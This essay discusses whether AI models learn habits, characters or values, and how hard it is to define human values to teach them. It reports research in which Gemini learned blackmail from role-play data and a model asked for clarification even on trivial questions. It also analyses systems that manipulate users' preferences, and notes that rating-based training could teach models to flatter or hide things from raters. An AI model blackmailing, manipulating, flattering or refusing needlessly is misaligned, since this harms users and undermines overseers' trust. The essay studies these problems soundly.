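Some evidence suggests that examples teach a model habits rather than values. The Google DeepMind team once tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask without learning when or why, and it began asking all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

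Other evidence, besides the effect of the name Claude, suggests that models learn characters. In another Google DeepMind research update, the team trained Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 ordinary prompts. Flash picked up a tendency to blackmail when a larger Gemini model had written the answers, but mostly did not when models from other developers had written them. About 540 of the prompts involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with another model's stopped the blackmail, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers think Gemini resorts to blackmail because it tends to commit fully to the role it is playing.

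The best evidence that a model learned reasons is that one trained only to give advice later acted better itself. But this result is also consistent with the model having learned to act as a character who both gives good advice and follows it.

Better tests would use cases where the three explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose a model has learned not to read an employee's private emails.

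| Test | If it learned a reason | If it learned a character | If it learned a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee asks it to read her emails and find a lost receipt | It reads them | It does whatever the character would do | It still refuses |
| It comes across a colleague's medical notes in a shared folder | It leaves them alone | It leaves them alone if the character would | It may read them, because they are not emails |
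| It has to play a ruthless assistant, with real emails within reach | It plays the part and leaves the emails alone | It may read them | It probably leaves them alone |

Like the test psychologists use for habits in rats, the first test keeps the situation the same but removes the purpose of the behaviour. It can't distinguish acting for a reason from playing a character who understands reasons. To separate these, researchers could train two models on identical examples but give them different explanations. One might read that private emails are off limits because people deserve privacy, and the other because the company could be sued. The two models should then disagree about emails that nobody could sue over. According to the Google DeepMind team, Li and colleagues have already shown that documents a model reads before fine-tuning can change what it learns from the examples that follow.

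The third test checks whether a model has a value or is only playing a part. An actor who plays a poisoner doesn't put real poison in the cup, because his own values still apply while he is in the role. A model could likewise write a villain's threats in a story but refuse to send one from a working email account. If it sent the threat, its earlier good conduct was probably just another role, which it could drop when somebody offered it a new one. The difficulty is convincing the model that the account is real, since a model that suspects a test may treat the email as part of the story.

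## Whether there is one set of human values to learn, and whether copying it would be right

Even if a developer could show that its model had acquired a value and wasn't just playing a part, somebody would still have had to choose that value. People's answers about what they want depend on how the question is asked, people and cultures disagree, and whole societies have valued terrible things. These facts cast doubt on the common assumptions that there is something definite to teach machines and that a machine that learned it would act well.

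### Two bets

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed students pairs of bets. One pair included a likely win, with a 99% chance of paying $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance of paying $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely win. This is called a *preference reversal*. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then ran experiments intended to discredit the finding, but got the same result.

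A trader could exploit such a person. Suppose a woman would rather play the likely win, but considers it worth $3.90 and the long shot worth $5. The trader sells her the long shot for $5, swaps it for the likely win, which she prefers, and then buys the likely win back for $3.90. She has no bet, as at the start, and has lost $1.10.

A machine trying to learn her preferences would get her the likely win if it watched her choose, and the long shot if it asked her for prices. More data of either kind would only make it more confident in its conclusion. Developers who train language models on people's ratings face a similar problem, because raters can compare two answers or score each one. Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover reported in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) that the two methods disagreed about which answer was better around 60% of the time.

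Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, rather than looking up one they already have. Plott thought that people have stable preferences and discover them with practice. Some evidence supports Plott's view. When two other economists traded with volunteers who reversed their preferences, and took their money, most of the reversals disappeared within a few trades. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also traced most reversals to one mistake, setting too high a price on the long shot. People apparently do this because a question about dollars draws their attention to the $16 prize.

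Reversals are also very easy to find with these bets. The students all wanted money, and the two bets were about equally good ways of getting it, so a small influence could change which one they preferred. Nobody reverses their preference between winning $4 and winning $400. If people value most things for the sake of a few others, as de Font-Reaulx argues, their preference between two bets can change without any change in what they care about.

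This reply works less well when people have to trade one value against another. In a study from the early 1990s, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save different numbers of migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. On average, the groups offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. These people probably cared about birds before anyone asked, but it seems unlikely that they already had a price per bird. A machine would need such a price to set a budget for cleaning up ponds, though not if it only had to avoid harming birds needlessly.

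### What the smoker would want

De Font-Reaulx's smoker falsely believes that cigarettes hardly affect his health, and he consistently chooses to smoke. If the machine is to look beneath unstable choices for what people really care about, it seems it should also look beneath his stable one, find his dread of illness, and conclude that he doesn't really want to smoke. Philosophers call this his *informed* want, as opposed to his actual want, which is to smoke.

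Informed wants are attractive because the smoker himself would presumably agree that he had made a mistake, and correcting it leaves his dread of illness unchanged. But it is unclear how much information the informed version of him should have, or in what form. A month on a cancer ward might put him off smoking even if a table of cancer rates, which contains all the relevant risks, did not. But a month of watching films of air crashes might also put him off flying, although flying is very safe. Vivid experience can therefore correct a want or distort it, and the machine would need a way to distinguish the two.

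A fully informed person's desires may also be wrong for an ignorant one. Someone who knew how every detective story ended would not want to read one. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore proposed asking what the informed person would want his uninformed self to want. The informed person could then still want his uninformed self to read detective stories, but the machine would have to rely on the advice of an imaginary person whom nobody can consult.

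An assistant could just tell a smoker the risks, but that won't work if he refuses to listen, or if the machine has to decide for millions of people at once, such as how a health service should spend its money. Then it has to choose between what people want and what they would want if they knew the facts.

### Whose answers the models give

The World Values Survey has put the same questions to people in many countries since the 1980s. Researchers use it to draw the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places each country by its average answers. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators behind the map:

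- happiness
- trust in other people
- respect for authority
- willingness to sign petitions
- the importance of God
- whether homosexuality is justifiable
- whether abortion is justifiable
- national pride
- "post-materialism", roughly whether a person puts free speech and a say in government ahead of order and stable prices
- an index of autonomy, based on which qualities people think children should learn

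The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular ones at the top. The horizontal axis runs from "survival" values on the left, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values on the right, which include tolerance and trust.

Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and place it on the map. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) does this with 88 countries with complete data. It tells each model to answer without giving any reasoning, and repeats each question under ten versions of the instructions in each of several tones. It then standardises the answers and combines them into two scores, using the same procedure for models and countries.

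In June 2026 The Economist gave the survey to 25 leading models. According to *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Post, the models were often more secular than the average respondent in any country surveyed, and more sympathetic to environmental causes and civil rights. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went further than even Swedish respondents. Chinese models also gave mostly progressive answers on abortion and gay marriage, though DeepSeek V3.2 was notably conservative.

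Of the 25 models, all but Talkie were in the right half of the map. Talkie, which was trained only on text published before 1931, was more conservative and less secular than the others. It was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa, and no model gave answers like those from these countries.

So the values these models express by default don't represent humanity as a whole. Talkie suggests that the training text is part of the reason, and later fine-tuning probably matters too, but the map can't separate their effects. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) offers some evidence about the role of the text. It examined GPT-3, an early model, before developers had fine-tuned it much, and found that the model could replace or even reverse the values in a text in culturally predictable ways.

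Developers who have tried to train a different outlook have had mixed results. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok as an alternative to other chatbots, which it considered biased, and Grok 4.2 was the most conservative of the current models The Economist tested. But Il Post reports that when the Washington Post asked chatbots about American politics, Grok gave left-wing answers 40% of the time and right-wing answers 33% of the time. Arya, which the far-right social network Gab advertises as built on Christian values, often took progressive positions.

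A model's position on the map is a rough guide at best. Some of the questions, such as those about national pride, make little sense for a machine. The answers also depend on the language of the question. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, gave four models 260 items from the survey in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model. A person who answers differently in a second language is usually still recognisably the same person, but a model may not have one set of values that it expresses in every language.

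The map also doesn't show what models have learned *about* other people's values. A model that sounds Swedish when asked for its own view might still accurately describe a Nigerian grandmother's view of marriage. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested this kind of knowledge by having models answer for particular countries in particular waves of the survey and comparing their answers with what people there had said. The models represented differences between countries better than changes within them over time. A machine with that weakness might keep acting on a country's old values after its people's values had changed.

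Despite these differences, people have some values in common. Schwartz found the same ten values in dozens of countries, where people mainly disagreed about how to rank them. A Swede and a Nigerian may both value family and freedom but disagree about whether a daughter should marry against her parents' wishes. A machine advising the daughter couldn't work out what to say from a list of shared values. Averaging the whole world's answers wouldn't help much either, because the result would match nobody's outlook and the most populous countries would dominate it.

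### A machine that changes what people want

People also change their minds, and a machine can cause them to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing methods for training AI systems assume that preferences stay fixed. Stuart Russell, a co-author, hopes machines can learn preferences from behaviour, which requires that there be preferences to learn.

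In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and rates the first showing at −100. But that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each showing at +100. After three showings the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, and it keeps rising. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him, as long as it plans at least three steps ahead. They point out that systems for recommending videos or posts have much the same objective when trained to maximise clicks over time.

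Going by what Bob wanted at the beginning would protect him here, but if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system started learning from him, it would work to keep him one. This approach can even make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but would hate being one. A machine that serves his original ambition will talk him into poetry and keep him at it, however much he comes to dislike it.

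Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person a machine should serve, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement the machine serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It converts Bob and then pleases him |
| The person at the end | Any manipulation pays off if it leaves the person satisfied |
| The person at the beginning | The person can't change their mind, or ends up like Derek |
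| The person they would have become without the machine | It can't help them to improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, with a ban on changing them | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | It offers clickbait, which pleases people at once and disappoints them later |
| One version that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide which, and the machine may still push the person away from it |
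| Every version of the person, each of whom must prefer the result to having no machine | It may be able to do nothing at all |

They suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles serving the person as they are at the end of an interaction, since raters judge an answer after reading it. Such training could teach a model to flatter its raters or hide things from them.

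Bob's numbers could also describe something admirable. Callard's student, who takes a course to learn to love classical music, might rate her first concert at −100 and later ones at +100, and nobody would accuse her teacher of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. The student asked for the change and Bob did not, but children don't ask to become honest either, and most people think their parents should teach them honesty anyway. To distinguish education from manipulation, we need a view about which changes are good or which methods of persuasion are fair, and we can't get that view from the person's preferences before and after the change.

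Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. That is true, but unlike most friends, an AI system may be trained on its interactions with millions of people and run by a company that is paid for their clicks.

### From what people value to what is right

David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality would describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how things ought to be. The University of Hong Kong's *Module* on values, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of someone who argues that there is nothing wrong with being selfish because everybody is selfish. The conclusion doesn't follow unless we add that whatever everybody does is all right, which few people accept once it is stated. The notes also mention a survey which concluded that many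 young people in Hong Kong saw nothing wrong with corruption, but that finding doesn't settle whether they are right.

In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson argue that a machine that simply copies people's values will also copy their mistakes, and that it cannot identify those mistakes through observation alone. For example, such a machine built in a slaveholding society would have learned to help people keep slaves.

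They propose giving the machine ethical principles and letting it use observation to find out how they apply. One principle is that you should act on your reasons only if you could still achieve your purpose when everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose the furniture shop's machine considers falsely promising delivery by Friday to close a sale. If every shop gave false dates whenever it helped a sale, customers would stop believing delivery dates and the false promise would no longer close the sale, so the principle forbids it. Whether customers would stop believing is a factual question that a machine can investigate, but the principle itself doesn't come from watching customers.

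Defenders of value learning can answer that they never meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". They start from the moral premise that a machine ought to serve what people value, and use observation to learn what that is. This form of argument is legitimate, but the premise needs defending, and the example of the slave society makes it look false as it stands.

They can also point out that people's values include standards for criticising their other values. Slave societies contained abolitionists, and many slaveholders professed a religion that told them to love their neighbours. A machine that learned these values could have used them to conclude that slavery was wrong. But it would also have learned the slaveholders' excuses, and needed some reason to side with the abolitionists, who were for a long time in the minority.

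Kim, Hooker and Donaldson have to justify their principles too. They try to derive them from what it means to act for a reason, but many philosophers doubt that anyone can do this. A machine might also evade the principle about false dates by describing its reasons so narrowly that hardly any other shop would share them. Still, they are surely right that a principle needs a source, and most replies to them suggest one.

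### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a powerful machine should aim at humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He gave the example of someone who picks box A because she thinks it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. In a sense, she wants box B. The machine would work out what everyone wants in this sense, and act where people's wishes agreed.

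This would deal with the case of the smoker, and perhaps that of the slaveholder, since many defences of slavery rested on false beliefs about the people enslaved. It would also let the machine's values improve as people's do, instead of fixing them when it is switched on.

Nobody knows whether people would want the same things if they knew more. Two people who disagree about abortion may agree on every medical fact, and more thought might only make each of them better at defending their side. Their conclusions could also depend on which facts they learned first and who they discussed them with. If people still wanted different things, a machine that acted only on the wishes they shared could do little.

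Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's proposal as serving one privileged version of a person, and somebody has to choose that version. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" also remains, because what people *would* want is still a fact about them. A cruel man might learn everything there is to know and still be cruel. The claim that a machine should do what people would want on reflection is still a moral premise, though it is much easier to accept than the claim that a machine should do whatever they want now.

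### Fair ways of disagreeing

People who disagree deeply about morality have to share the world with intelligent machines, so Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, looks for principles that all these people could accept as fair. He thinks this is the task, rather than finding the true moral theory and building it into machines. These principles might come from an overlap between moral traditions, from a vote, or from the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society.

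In 2023 Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance in five experiments with 2,508 people. Participants played a game in which group members harvested trees from fields of unequal quality, and each chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. The assistant could raise the group's total harvest, which meant helping players who already had good fields, or it could help whoever was worst off. People who chose before they knew which field they would get were more likely to tell it to help the worst off, and they tended to stand by that choice after learning their position. These results may not extend to disputes such as abortion, where some people's religion forbids one of the options.

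Voting has a difficulty of its own. Suppose three people rank what an assistant should put first.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Honesty | Kindness | Obedience |
| Ben | Kindness | Obedience | Honesty |
| Chloe | Obedience | Honesty | Kindness |

Two of the three people put honesty above kindness, two put kindness above obedience, and two put obedience above honesty. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whoever sets the order of the votes determines the result.

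A fair procedure doesn't avoid moral premises either, since it assumes that everyone's view should count. Someone who thinks God has already settled the matter may see no reason to put it to a vote. Gabriel's approach is still usefully more modest than the alternatives, because a person can accept losing a fair vote while still believing that the others are wrong.

### Human rights as a target

Governments have agreed on at least one list of moral principles. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with no votes against, though eight countries, including Saudi Arabia and South Africa, abstained. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) divides the declaration's main articles into two groups. Articles 3 to 21 are mostly negative rights, or freedoms from interference, such as freedom from torture, and Articles 22 to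 27 are mostly positive rights, such as the right to education.

*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) recommends human rights as a partial basis for aligning AI across cultures, because they have "qualified but significant" validity in different cultures. Gabriel sees the appeal but raises two problems. The first is that negative rights, though widely supported, cover little and give designers less to aim at than positive rights would. The second is that human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it isn't obvious what they require of a machine. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) relies on negative rights, and places the duties on the organisations that develop AI and on mechanisms inside the systems.

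Google researchers Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran (2026) tested whether the Declaration could be made specific enough to guide training in *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* They had two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, assess 100 simulated cases in which an AI agent had gone wrong, using two sets of standards for each case. One was based on the Declaration and the principles of human rights law. The other, AIR 2024, combined safety rules from 8 government policies and 16 company guidelines.

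In one case, a user who had invented a self-locking surgical stitch asked an agent whether anyone had described it before. The agent missed a description in a Japanese manual and wrongly said the user could patent it. The assessors noticed the mistake under both sets of standards. Under AIR 2024, they treated it as risky advice in a regulated industry and recommended disclaimers and a patent lawyer. Under the human rights standards, they noted that a patent might keep an affordable medical device from patients. They recommended consulting clinical experts and considering licences that would protect access in poor countries.

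The researchers also told the assessors to consider how vulnerable the affected people were and whether the harm could be undone. This helps because a list of rights alone doesn't show how serious each violation is. Losing a payment, for example, is less serious than losing a life partly because the money can be refunded.

The experiment shows that a model can turn broad principles into particular criticisms, which is relevant to the complaint that human rights are too vague for engineers. It does not show that the criticisms would make a model behave better, because the researchers didn't train one on them. A model told to look for effects on rights will naturally mention rights. The user with the surgical stitch mainly needed the agent to find the Japanese manual, and neither set of recommendations would have achieved that. Some inventors would also resent being lectured about licensing.

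Vazquez Llorente and colleagues accept that rights conflict and that legal cultures resolve these conflicts differently. They would like a machine to consult court decisions and local frameworks instead of balancing rights by itself. Some rights, however, should not be balanced at all. *UDHRBench* (2026) notes that training on people's ratings generally rewards answers that weigh both sides, while international law allows no such weighing for slavery or torture. A model that habitually weighs both sides could therefore go wrong on the questions where people most want it to be firm. Miller's point about taboos applies here, since a prohibition on torture differs from a strong preference against it.

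### What it would mean to learn values correctly

The Declaration could be a good target because so many governments agreed to it, or because people have these rights whether or not any government agrees. Philosophers who favour the second kind of explanation are *moral realists*, who think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. Anti-realists deny this in several ways.

For a realist, a machine learns values correctly if it comes to believe what is true about right and wrong. To act well, it must also care about what is right. What people value is evidence of what is right, but they may all be mistaken. Talkie may have learned accurately what people before 1931 thought about women or empire, and a realist can say that it learned their errors too. Some realists hold that moral facts are natural facts, perhaps about what makes people flourish. They can accept that "ought"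 doesn't mean the same as any description and still expect a machine to learn about goodness by investigating the world, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O although the word "water" had never meant that. Others think that moral facts are not natural facts, and that a machine would have to recognise them by reflection.

Anti-realists give different accounts. A relativist would say that Talkie's values were correct by the standards of its sources and incorrect by ours, and that no further standard decides between them. An expressivist thinks that moral judgements express attitudes, such as approval or condemnation, rather than report facts. When she calls Talkie's views on women wrong, she condemns them as seriously as anybody would, but she doesn't mean that the machine failed to detect a fact. An error theorist thinks that all claims about right and wrong are false, so he can ask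 only whether a machine accurately represents what people care about, and whether he likes what it does.

*Constructivists* hold that values are correct if the right procedure would produce them. On that view, Yudkowsky's extrapolation or Gabriel's fair choice would determine which values are correct, as well as help a machine find them. If two equally good procedures gave different results, a realist would suspect that at least one result was wrong, while a constructivist might have to accept both.

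The disagreement would matter most if a capable machine reached a moral conclusion that nearly everyone rejected, such as that keeping pets is as bad as keeping slaves. A relativist could say at once that the machine had failed to learn our values. A realist would have to allow that it might have discovered a moral truth, as the first abolitionists did, or that its training might have gone wrong. She has no independent way to measure wrongness, so she would have to examine the machine's reasons. An expressivist deciding whether to change her own view of keeping pets would have to do the same.
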